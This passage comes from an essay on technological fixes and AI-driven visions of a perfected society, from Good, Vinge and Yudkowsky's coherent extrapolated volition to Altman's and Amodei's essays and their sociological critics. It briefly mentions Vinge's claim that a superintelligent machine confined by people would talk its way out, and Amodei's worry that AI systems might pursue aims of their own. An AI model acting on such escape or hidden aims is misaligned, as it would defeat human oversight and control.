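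To succeed, a technology has to contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine produces immunity in nearly any child, whoever gives it. Its makers can therefore do most of the difficult work in advance, and it succeeds even in a badly run health system. The results of a reading method, by contrast, depend on the teacher, the class and the home.

People must also be able to judge the effects by criteria that few dispute. With a measles vaccine, for example, they can check whether a vaccinated child catches the disease. *The Vaccine Exception*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts vaccines with face masks, whose benefits vary with the material, the fit and how close people stand to one another. Researchers therefore get much clearer feedback on a vaccine than on a mask.

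Research helps most when it improves an existing standard technique. Vaccine researchers have had one for more than two centuries, but no method of teaching reading has ever won general acceptance, so each new method builds little on earlier ones.

The rules explain the other cases fairly well. Iodized salt easily meets them, because the iodine itself prevents the deficiency and a doctor can see whether goitres disappear. Laptops fail them because a laptop does not itself cause learning. New York's square-root rule predicts how far an ambulance has to travel, and a shorter trip was most of what the city wanted from its ambulances. For fires, distance was only one factor, along with landlords, insurers and old buildings. At DOGE, people disagreed about what counted as waste, so no model could have scored contracts in a way that everyone accepted.

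The requirement for an existing technique is the weakest of the three. It would have counted against the first vaccine, which came from folk wisdom and trial and error. Sarewitz and Nelson would probably reply that they were advising governments on where to expect quick progress, and that a problem which fails the rules may still deserve long-term research. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules to screen technologies, as one step in a longer process of choosing between them. A problem can also move from one group to the other. If software that adapts to each pupil keeps doing well in trials, parts of teaching may come closer to meeting the rules, as vaccination does.

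Even a very good fix needs people to accept it. Sarewitz and Nelson noted in 2008 that opposition to vaccines had never stopped their long-term advance. But in 2025 the United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years, nearly all in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. Two doses of the vaccine still protect about 97% of the people who receive them. Raising that figure to 100% might not persuade parents who have decided to refuse the vaccine.

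## AI as the means to a perfected society, 1993–2026

While Weinberg looked for a separate device for each social problem, some mathematicians and computer scientists hoped for one invention that would supply all the others. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called that first machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

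In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded".

Vinge is an unlikely source for plans to perfect society, because he thought greater intelligence would change everything in ways no one could foresee, and he considered human extinction one possible result. He also doubted that people could confine a superintelligent machine, since one that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk its way out. He didn't think governments could prevent such machines from being built either, because automation gives such an advantage that a country that banned them would only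 ensure that someone else built them first.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil kept Vinge's term but described much of what Vinge had said nobody could foresee. He extrapolated from the falling price of computing to date the Singularity to 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines, and tiny robots to stop ageing and clean up pollution.

DeepMind, which Hassabis and two colleagues founded in London in 2010, turned the idea into a two-step company plan, first to solve intelligence and then to use it on everything else. The best evidence for the plan so far is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

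But protein folding suited the method unusually well. Laboratories had measured about 170,000 protein shapes for the program to learn from, researchers agreed on what counted as a right answer, and a contest had scored rival methods every two years since 1994. AlphaFold was also a specialised program, so DeepMind solved this piece of "everything else" before anyone had solved intelligence in general.

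### Yudkowsky's attempt not to choose the goal

If a machine could remake the world, whoever wrote its goals would be choosing everyone's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the programmers write a procedure for finding out what humanity wants, without deciding the answer in advance.

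The AI first works out what each person wants, which may differ from what he asks for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred must choose between two boxes and points to box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

The AI then takes the same correction much further by predicting what Fred would want if he knew more, had far longer to think and were more like the person he wishes to be. If Fred smokes but wishes he had no craving, the AI counts him as wanting to stop. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry in an online community's encyclopedia, quotes a further condition, that people "had grown up farther together". So the AI also has to predict how Fred and everyone else would change one another by living and arguing together.

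Next, the AI compares these predictions for all of humanity and acts only where they agree. Suppose that, after all this reflection, 97 of every 100 people would want to end malaria, while 55 would want everyone to live in big cities and 45 would hate it. The AI would end malaria but would not make everyone live in big cities. Yudkowsky wanted it to require more agreement for actions that would steer humanity toward a narrower range of futures, and to give objections more weight than approval.

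Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list post that extrapolated humankind could also replace the procedure. It "may choose to change its dynamic", or to write something other than an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, to stop the programmers of an AI from hijacking humanity's destiny and to remove any reason for people to fight over who wrote the code. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents the proposal as a way around disagreement among moral philosophers, since nobody has to choose one moral theory to program into the AI.

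The proposal drops the aims assumption more fully than Saint-Simon or the technocrats did, but it needs extreme forms of the knowledge and prediction assumptions. The AI must know eight billion people better than they know themselves and predict how they would change in conditions that will never occur.

LessWrong lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of the main problems. Two people could learn every fact about abortion and still disagree. Some people might move further apart, because a fanatic who became more like the person he wishes he were could become more fanatical. If people agreed on very little, the AI would do very little, which might be safe but would not perfect society. Lowering the level of agreement the AI requires would let it do more, but choosing that level is as political as choosing a voting system.

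People also disagree about whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky included all living humans, arguing that anyone left out would have a reason to fight. He thought the procedure would look after other creatures if people, on reflection, would want it to, but this makes a chimpanzee's welfare depend on human sympathy.

Another objection is that a few researchers chose the procedure. Yudkowsky could reply that every procedure has to start with somebody, and that his could at least rewrite itself. That is fair, but the first version determines who has a say in the rewriting.

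Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* described an older form of the danger, in which a ruler who claims to serve people's "real" selves can ignore what they actually say. If Fred protests at what the AI is doing, it can reply that a wiser Fred would be grateful. The AI may be right, but Fred has no way to check. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome in advance and veto it. This might prevent an obvious catastrophe, but would probably miss a mistake that took fifty years to show. Habermas would add that predicting the result of a discussion is different from holding one.

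Yudkowsky had doubts from the start. In his introduction he joked that the paper would be out of date within weeks, then added that it had become outdated in two days. According to LessWrong, he later thought he had confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a nice place to live. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that a goal this complicated was far out of reach for a first attempt at advanced AI.

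### Altman's dividend for every adult

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chose a goal that is much easier to define. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years, roughly as the price of computing had. He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so robots that build houses, and other robots that build those robots, would make nearly everything cheap. But income would move from workers to owners, so he proposed taxing companies and land and sharing the proceeds equally.

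Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the company tax. Companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares. Altman proposed a second tax of 2.5% a year on the value of privately held land, payable in dollars. He put the value of American companies at $50 trillion and of private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because the taxes would make them less attractive to own:

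($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Altman rounded this to about $13,500 a year for each adult.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of only about 7% a year, which he said matched the rate over the past century. So the payment doesn't depend on AI transforming the economy, though it would be larger if AI did.

Altman's figure of a 15% fall in asset prices is more doubtful. Suppose a field brings in $5,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, so they pay $100,000 for it. With a yearly tax of 2.5% of the price, they would pay only about $66,700, a third less, because the tax would take about $1,670 a year and leave them a 5% return. If everything Altman wanted to tax fell in price by a third, the payment would drop to about $10,700. Investors might accept lower returns if most large assets carried the tax, so his figure is possible, but it needs an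 argument.

About $8,500 of each payment would arrive as shares. Someone who needed the money for groceries would have to sell them, and if most people did, sellers would need to find buyers for up to $2 trillion of shares a year. The sum also includes the value of all American companies, although only the big ones would pay.

Altman expected $13,500 to buy far more than it does today, which is reasonable for anything robots can make. But in his example of a cheap house, the buyer already owns the land. If every tenant in a popular city had another $13,500, landlords could raise the rent, because robots can't make more land near the centre. The technocrats' energy certificates had the same problem with scarce goods such as a flat overlooking the sea.

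Altman concluded that "a great future isn't complicated", because it needs only technology to create wealth and policy to distribute it fairly. He said little about how to persuade the owners of the largest companies to give up 2.5% of those companies every year, which would be harder than setting the tax rates.

### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the most careful defence of the bottleneck assumption, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

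Amodei asks how much greater intelligence helps with a particular task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He compares this to an air force that has plenty of pilots but no planes, which gains little from hiring another pilot. He lists five limits. Cells and machines work at their own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments also restrict what AI can do, as do the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

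This improves on DeepMind's motto because it turns the bottleneck assumption into a separate question for each field. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting on cells, animals and patients. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks. The drug would still take just over four years, so development would be only about two and a half times faster.

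Amodei nevertheless expects major biological discoveries to come at least ten times as fast, mainly because many projects could run at once. He estimates that about one discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another. He concludes that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

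The evidence is suggestive but relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks 25 years late because it worked, and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that would have wasted those years. Researchers who make several discoveries may be cleverer than their colleagues, or the first success may have brought them money and good students.

His argument about clinical trials is stronger. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and statistics supports this. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth of the patients, perhaps 100 instead of 2,500. If AI found much better drugs, part of the delay would disappear too.

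Amodei's predictions include an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He supports the lifespan prediction by pointing out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he admits that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing old age. He also notes that people might double the lifespan within ten years without knowing it, because nobody would have lived that long yet.

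Other readers thought him too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that he gives no reason why AI should stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but that further intelligence will bring diminishing gains as other limits take over. If he is wrong about the diminishing gains, his timetable is too slow, although a smarter AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

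### His confidence falls outside biology

Amodei is "not as confident" about poverty as about medicine, because an economy is very complex and involves many human constraints. He is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem that Mises raised, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to it even if it could. He is more hopeful about AI as an adviser. He notes that planners in several East Asian countries achieved growth of about 10% a year by using a few policy levers, and that AI finance ministers might match them. New technology might add another 10%. He calls the resulting 20% annual growth a "dream scenario" and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years.

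Growth of 20% a year would not bring the region to China's level, about $13,000 a head, by the shorter end of that range. Starting from the $2,000 a head that he gives, it would produce about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region's population also grows by about 2.5% a year, so if the 20% refers to the whole economy, income per head would reach only about $9,700 after ten years, though that would still be an extraordinary achievement.

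He is even less sure about politics. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace, since both sides in a conflict can use it and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He also imagines AI helping judges to be more impartial, citizens to find common ground, and people to learn which public services they have a right to. He says these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

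He has no clear answers about work. He thinks the present economy will stop making sense once AI can do nearly everything cheaply, and mentions possible replacements, including a universal basic income and AI systems that distribute resources. He says none of them could be judged without a lot of experimentation.

Amodei's confidence falls from field to field in roughly the order one would expect from Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, which a vaccine meets but a new constitution does not. In that sense, he applies the engineering view to medicine and increasingly doubts it in other fields.

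Amodei's phrase "constraints from humans" is more questionable. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fears. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the booms. An engineer could count these residents as a constraint on supersonic flight, but they could equally object that the booms restricted their own lives. Amodei also worries about people who "opt out" of AI's benefits, as opponents of vaccines do. He rules out forcing them and hopes that better understanding of science will persuade them, whereas Popper would want to check whether some of them had noticed a real fault.

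Amodei is unusually open about the risk of sounding like a prophet. He says AI leaders often put him off by talking as if their mission were to lead people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous "to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". Yet his essay ends close to the aims assumption. He admits that not everyone will share the values in his picture, but he finds something "blindingly obvious" about it, as if many attempts to imagine a good world would arrive at roughly the same place. He starts from the claim that children shouldn't die of preventable disease and moves in a few steps to the rule of law and democracy. Nearly everyone accepts the claim about children, but people already disagree about how much of their income strangers should pay to save them.

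### Abundance with nobody in charge

Someone can believe that more technology would solve society's problems without wanting a central planner. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that more technology can solve any material problem. But he denied being a utopian, cited Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge they need, and listed unelected experts who practise "social engineering" among his enemies.

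Hayek's argument counts against a ministry of AI, but it doesn't show that inventors left alone would solve every material problem. Andreessen also wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and compared preventing the AI that would have saved them to murder. If AI would have cured a disease, a delay does kill people. But the same reasoning applies to harm that a delay would have prevented, so Andreessen would have to know in advance which effect is larger, despite his own suspicion of experts' foresight.

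Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) is shorter and less combative. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", that everyone would have a team of virtual experts, and that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. His main worry was a shortage of chips and electricity, which could make AI a tool mostly for the rich, or something countries fight wars over. A cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would make the climate easier to fix, but governments would still have to agree on who pays and what temperature to aim for.

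In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, though people would go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He called intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and wrote that with plenty of both "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Most of the objections from Hayek to Habermas concern the condition of good governance.

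Altman also wanted AI to pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term", which is close to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. His example of failure was the social media feed, which serves people's wish to keep scrolling rather than what they would choose on reflection. He didn't explain how anyone would find out what people collectively want, but he asked the world to start discussing it soon. A year later, Fortune reported that he thought the singularity was already here.

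### Taxes, restraint and the wealth fund, 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returned to the country of geniuses and assessed it as a national security adviser would. The geniuses might have aims of their own, or might work for terrorists or a dictator. Even if they peacefully took part in the economy, they could put most people out of work.

In 2024 he expected people to stay useful for some time by specialising in whatever AI did relatively badly. By 2026 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He doubted that specialising would protect wages for long, because if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even the small cost of dealing with the person may not be worth paying. He also feared that a few owners would control policy once the economy no longer needed everyone else. He noted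 that Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output, which would be about $600 billion today, and that Musk already had about $700 billion.

Amodei's remedies include philanthropy, better data on jobs, and progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. He describes them as ways to "buy time" until AI itself can, he hopes, help to "restructure markets in ways that work for everyone". He therefore ends by again treating intelligence as the missing ingredient.

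He sounds much like Popper on regulation. He wants limited, simple rules while people learn whether there is evidence for stronger ones, and he warns that rules often backfire. But learning takes time, and he thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two off, followed by a century of progress in a decade. A legislature that needs three years to notice a mistake and pass an amendment would be correcting rules for an earlier generation of AI.

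He also imagines a future in which an AI watches nearly everything people do and tells them what to do at each moment. They might live well by following its advice, but without freedom or pride in what they have done. Someone who finds this repellent, as Amodei does, already rejects the idea that good results alone justify authority.

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper. OpenAI compared the coming change to industrialisation, which had led to the New Deal, and proposed to share prosperity, reduce risks and give people wide access to AI. The paper's best-known idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI also proposed unemployment benefits that rise automatically when the figures get worse, and trials of a four-day week.

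The web page says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough", which sounds like Popper's utopian engineer, but a trial of a four-day week is a clearly piecemeal reform. OpenAI also called the ideas a starting point that people could change or choose among through the democratic process. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

The proposal for the fund is much vaguer than Altman's 2021 plan. The paper doesn't specify a tax rate or a payment amount. Gardels quotes its statement that policymakers and AI companies should decide together how to finance the fund, so the companies would help set their own contribution. At the rate in Altman's plan, a fund that kept its shares would own about 22% of every large company after ten years, and someone would have to decide how to vote those shares.

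Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, welcomed the proposals for deregulation but objected to what he saw as central planning. That is a weak objection to the fund, which would leave prices and managers in place. Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that some critics considered the ideas a cover for avoiding regulation, and Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treated them as advertising. In its favour, OpenAI's paper warned that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder).

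### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table shows where each author stands on the five assumptions. "Weak form" means correcting mistakes as they appear.

| | Aims | Knowledge | Prediction | Bottleneck | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Denies | Denies | Denies for planners, implies for AI's benefits | States, for material problems | Denies for experts, implies for inventors |
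| Altman, 2024 | Implies: prosperity for all | Does not discuss | Implies, in outline | States, along with energy and chips | Implies |
| Amodei, 2024 | Implies, with doubts | Denies for a whole economy | Weak form | States for biology, doubts for politics | Denies for companies |
| Altman, 2025 | Leaves to collective choice | Implies | Weak form | States, adding "good governance" | Leaves limits to society |
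| Amodei, 2026 | Implies | Does not discuss | Weak form | Denies for the risks, implies for later reforms | Denies for companies |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Implies: prosperity for all | Does not discuss | Weak form | Denies for sharing the gains | Leaves policy to voters |

The main change is in the bottleneck column. In 2024 the executives wrote mostly about what more intelligence could achieve, while in 2026 they wrote about taxes, regulation and self-restraint, which more intelligence does not provide. Amodei now describes AI as such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all. Altman's tone also changed. SmarterX, a marketing blog, quotes him as writing in April 2026 that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

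The difference between Amodei's two essays is easy to exaggerate, since some of it comes from the question he set himself. Fortune (2026) points out that he had warned of catastrophic risks for years, and he said in 2024 that he normally wrote about risks and was making an exception. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* calls his first essay an "optimistic blueprint", but he offered it as a set of guesses about what might happen if everything went right.

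The authority column changed less than it appears to. OpenAI invited voters to choose how to share the gains from superintelligence, but not whether to build it. Altman had called the changes unstoppable in 2021. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought export controls on chips might give the democracies a few years to build it more carefully, and by September he was calling on the whole industry to moderate its pace.

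Vinge made this argument in 1993, and it may be correct. If it is, no company can prevent superintelligence by giving up alone, and each may reasonably ask why it should be the only one to lose its business. But the argument doesn't give any company the right to go ahead, and the public could still set limits for all of them.

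## Sociological criticism of these AI visions, and the evidence from adoption, 2019–2026

In their essays, the executives wrote much more about what AI could do than about the courts, offices and ministries that would have to use it. Sociologists, and computer scientists who have read sociology, start their criticism with those institutions. That criticism was mostly theoretical until companies used AI widely enough for economists to measure the results.

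### What a risk score leaves out

Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. A program compares details such as his age and criminal record with past cases and estimates how likely he is to miss his court date. Computer scientists worried that such programs would treat black defendants unfairly, so they wrote mathematical definitions of fairness into them. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that this could not work by itself, because fairness is a property of the whole court and the program is only one part of it. The paper described five mistakes, which it called traps.

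The "framing trap" is modeling too little of the system. Suppose the makers of a program promise equal treatment, and it rates 20 of every 100 black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants as high risk. The judge jails all 20 of the black defendants, but releases 10 of the white defendants because she believes them when they say they will come back. The two groups' scores are equal, as promised, but twice as many of the high-risk black defendants are in jail.

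The "formalism trap" is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score called COMPAS made different kinds of error for black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score was equally accurate for both. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would miss court, and 20 of 100 in another. The program rates 48 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 36 would miss court, and 16 in the second, of whom 12 would. The high-risk label is therefore right 75% of the time in each group. But among people who would have turned up, it wrongly marks 12 of 50 in the first group, or 24%, and only 4 of 80 in the second, or 5%.

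Mathematics cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. Selbst and colleagues thought a court might worry most about jailing people needlessly, whereas an employer who wrongly interviews a weak applicant loses only an hour. They also pointed out that the legality of a decision can depend on how people reach it. An employer who sacks someone because of her race breaks the law, even if he could have sacked her lawfully for another reason.

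Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, which leads to the "portability trap" of reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't fit. For example, a score built to predict missed court hearings in a city with night buses may mislead a judge in a rural county. People there miss hearings because they have no car, so the score would partly measure poverty.

The "ripple effect trap" is forgetting that people change their behaviour when a new tool arrives. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or ignore it because she resents a private company telling her how to judge. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider risk scores in 2011. Judges there released slightly more people at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

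Finally, someone who starts from the program never asks whether the court needs one. Selbst and colleagues called this the "solutionism trap", borrowing Morozov's word. A risk score only predicts who will miss court. In New York City, whoever thought of sending text messages to remind people of their court dates had asked why people miss them, and the messages reduced missed appearances by about a fifth. They are a technological fix too, but a very simple one.

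A defender of the scores can point out that judges are not very good at predicting risk either. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York records to simulate having a program rank defendants by risk. They estimated that the city could jail up to 42% fewer people without any increase in crime. The simulation assumed that judges would follow the ranking, but Kentucky's judges did not follow the scores they were given.

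Selbst and colleagues recommended that engineers include at least one social element in the model, such as how judges respond, and evaluate the tool by what the court then does. Engineers can follow this advice, and it helps with the weak form of the prediction assumption. It helps much less with the aims assumption, because people in the same county still disagree about what a fair court would do.

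### Machines that work alone

A judge can ignore a score, but she has no say when companies decide which kinds of AI to develop. Siddarth and colleagues worry about that earlier decision. They argue that AI companies measure success by how well a machine performs without human help. A developer who wants to do well on that measure will spend more on the machine and involve fewer people, so a small team ends up controlling a great deal of money.

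Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They calculated the investment per employee and found it roughly equal to Soviet investment in 1975 divided by the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison is weak because Gosplan directed investment for a whole country, while OpenAI directed it for one line of research. Any small team with an expensive machine would also look powerful by this measure.

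The critics make a better point about the people hidden behind a machine that seems autonomous. Thousands of workers label its data and rate its answers, and a few engineers decide what counts as a good answer. Users who think they are dealing with an independent intelligence are less likely to ask who made those decisions.

Some critics on the left would blame capitalism instead, since a company that wants profit will misuse any technique. Siddarth and colleagues answer that social media companies pursued clicks and viewing time, which are poor measures even of long-run profit. They add that cryptocurrency firms are just as capitalist but do different kinds of harm, such as speculation and hacking. This suggests that the technique influences the harm, but it doesn't rule out incentives as a cause, because a company may choose clicks when its investors want quick growth.

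The critics would prefer machines that do what people do badly. One of their favourite examples is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is also the best evidence for DeepMind's motto. They object to the general machine that is supposed to come next.

But the people who own a machine do not necessarily direct its use. Millions of people already use AI for their own purposes, several companies compete to serve them, and anyone can download some fairly strong models and run them without permission. In *AI as social technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi suggest that the outcome may depend on how capable small, cheap models become. If these can do much of the work of big models, power will spread out more than if the biggest models keep a decisive lead.

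In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues also considered the pursuit of general machine intelligence unproductive. That judgement has held up poorly, at least in mathematics and programming. But their worry about power does not depend on it, because a small group's control of the machines is a more serious problem if the machines work.

### How a picture of the future gains authority

In a 2009 study, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a responsible guardian that could contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented reactors as a way to develop the nation. People in the two countries argued about different things, even though the physics was the same. Jasanoff and Kim called such a shared picture a sociotechnical imaginary. Jasanoff later defined these imaginaries as "collectively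 held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible.

"Publicly performed" means leaders keep presenting the picture in speeches, plans and budgets. "Institutionally stabilized" means organisations come to rely on it. For example, a ministry that has trained 5,000 nuclear engineers will find it hard to imagine a future without reactors. An imaginary therefore affects what people do before anyone knows whether it is correct.

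*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applied the idea to companies by comparing Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other in 2024. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both essays, although Altman's has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about ten times as many.

In the "self-exemption move", a writer distances himself from prophets and then makes a prophecy of his own. Amodei complained about AI leaders who sound like prophets, then forecast doubled lifespans. Altman did something similar within a couple of sentences, admitting that the story would not be entirely positive and then returning to how tremendous it would be.

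"Teleological naturalization" means presenting a choice as the next step in history. Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then described a path to the Intelligence Age as if it had always been there. He summed up decades of competing research programmes and investment decisions as "deep learning worked", which Barkett compares to a description of gravity.

In "qualified acknowledgment", the author admits a problem and then plays it down. Altman, for example, raised the loss of jobs and then said that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. That may be true, but it would have been little comfort to the lamplighters who lost their income.

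The fourth move is "implicit indispensability", in which readers could conclude for themselves that the future described needed these companies. Neither author mentioned competitors, investors or market share. "We" sometimes meant humanity and sometimes the company. The poor and the sick appeared as people whom AI would help, but they had no part in deciding what it should do.

Barkett's main argument is that two rivals with different personalities had good reason to write different essays. They used the same rhetorical moves anyway, probably partly because of their position. A company that wants to build something so powerful, with little regulation and no vote, needs to explain why it should be the one to build it.

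Barkett accepts that the essays are partly advertising to investors and regulators, which is all an economist might see in them, but argues that they also help to create the role of "steward of humanity's future", which nobody held before. Barkett studied two texts and collected no evidence about readers, so the study does not show whether the essays succeed in creating that role.

The similarity also has simpler explanations. Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men had years to pick up each other's habits of thought. Almost any optimistic essay about a technology mentions a risk and then explains why the author remains hopeful. A better test would include essays by the heads of other AI companies, or by AI optimists who don't run companies.

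Barkett also criticizes Amodei's hedges as decorative. One example is Amodei's openness to the idea that biology could make a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. But Amodei also doubted that a century of progress could fit into one year, which seems to be a real limit on his claim.

Two of the four moves weakened in the executives' writing of 2026, because Amodei and OpenAI now wrote openly about how much wealth AI companies might gather. But the claim that nobody can stop AI remained, and of the four it probably does the most to keep the public out of the decision.

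### One ideology or several?

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym "TESCREAL". They argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of engineering a superior kind of being, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They think this outlook explains why companies are trying to build general AI.

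The links between people are real. Open Philanthropy, whose leaders were close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to research on the risks of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round. But people who share donors and vocabulary can still want opposite things. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a statement by Yudkowsky's institute with Andreessen's manifesto. The institute wants an international "off switch" for AI, while Andreessen regards regulation as the enemy. A lawmaker who treated them as one movement could not satisfy both.

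Oldenburg and Papyshev also examined DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. DAIR criticizes other groups' imaginaries but has its own, in which communities shape technology for themselves and refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe all three outlooks as treating AI's course as predetermined, which seems unfair to people who want to switch AI off or refuse it.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) likewise puts free-market enthusiasts and longtermists in one programme, but its concept of "deep hype" is more useful. Ordinary hype ends soon, when the product arrives and either disappoints people or doesn't. Deep hype concerns a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises, so funding continues. Some of the executives' predictions can be checked, such as Amodei's about entry-level office jobs. His medical predictions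 are harder to check because their timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives.

The Vatican reached a similar criticism from a different starting point. In 2015 Pope Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of treating nature and people as raw material to control. *Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warned that AI could strengthen the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. It argued that this belief puts efficiency before human dignity, and it objected to a few powerful companies controlling the main applications. Pope Leo XIV repeated this last concern in his message for the World Day of Social Communications in January 2026.

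Arendt made much the same objection to treating people as material, without any theology. The Vatican's account of human dignity rests on beliefs that many people don't share, and the Church doesn't choose its leaders by popular vote either. These are fair reasons not to accept its authority, but they don't weaken the argument about efficiency. A hospital can treat more patients per hour by giving each less time to talk, but someone still has to decide whether that makes it a better hospital.

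### Machines that resemble markets and ministries

Most of these critics accept the picture of AI as an artificial mind and ask who will control it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject that picture in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large language model is more like a library, a market or a civil service than a person, because it too lets people use information that others have gathered.

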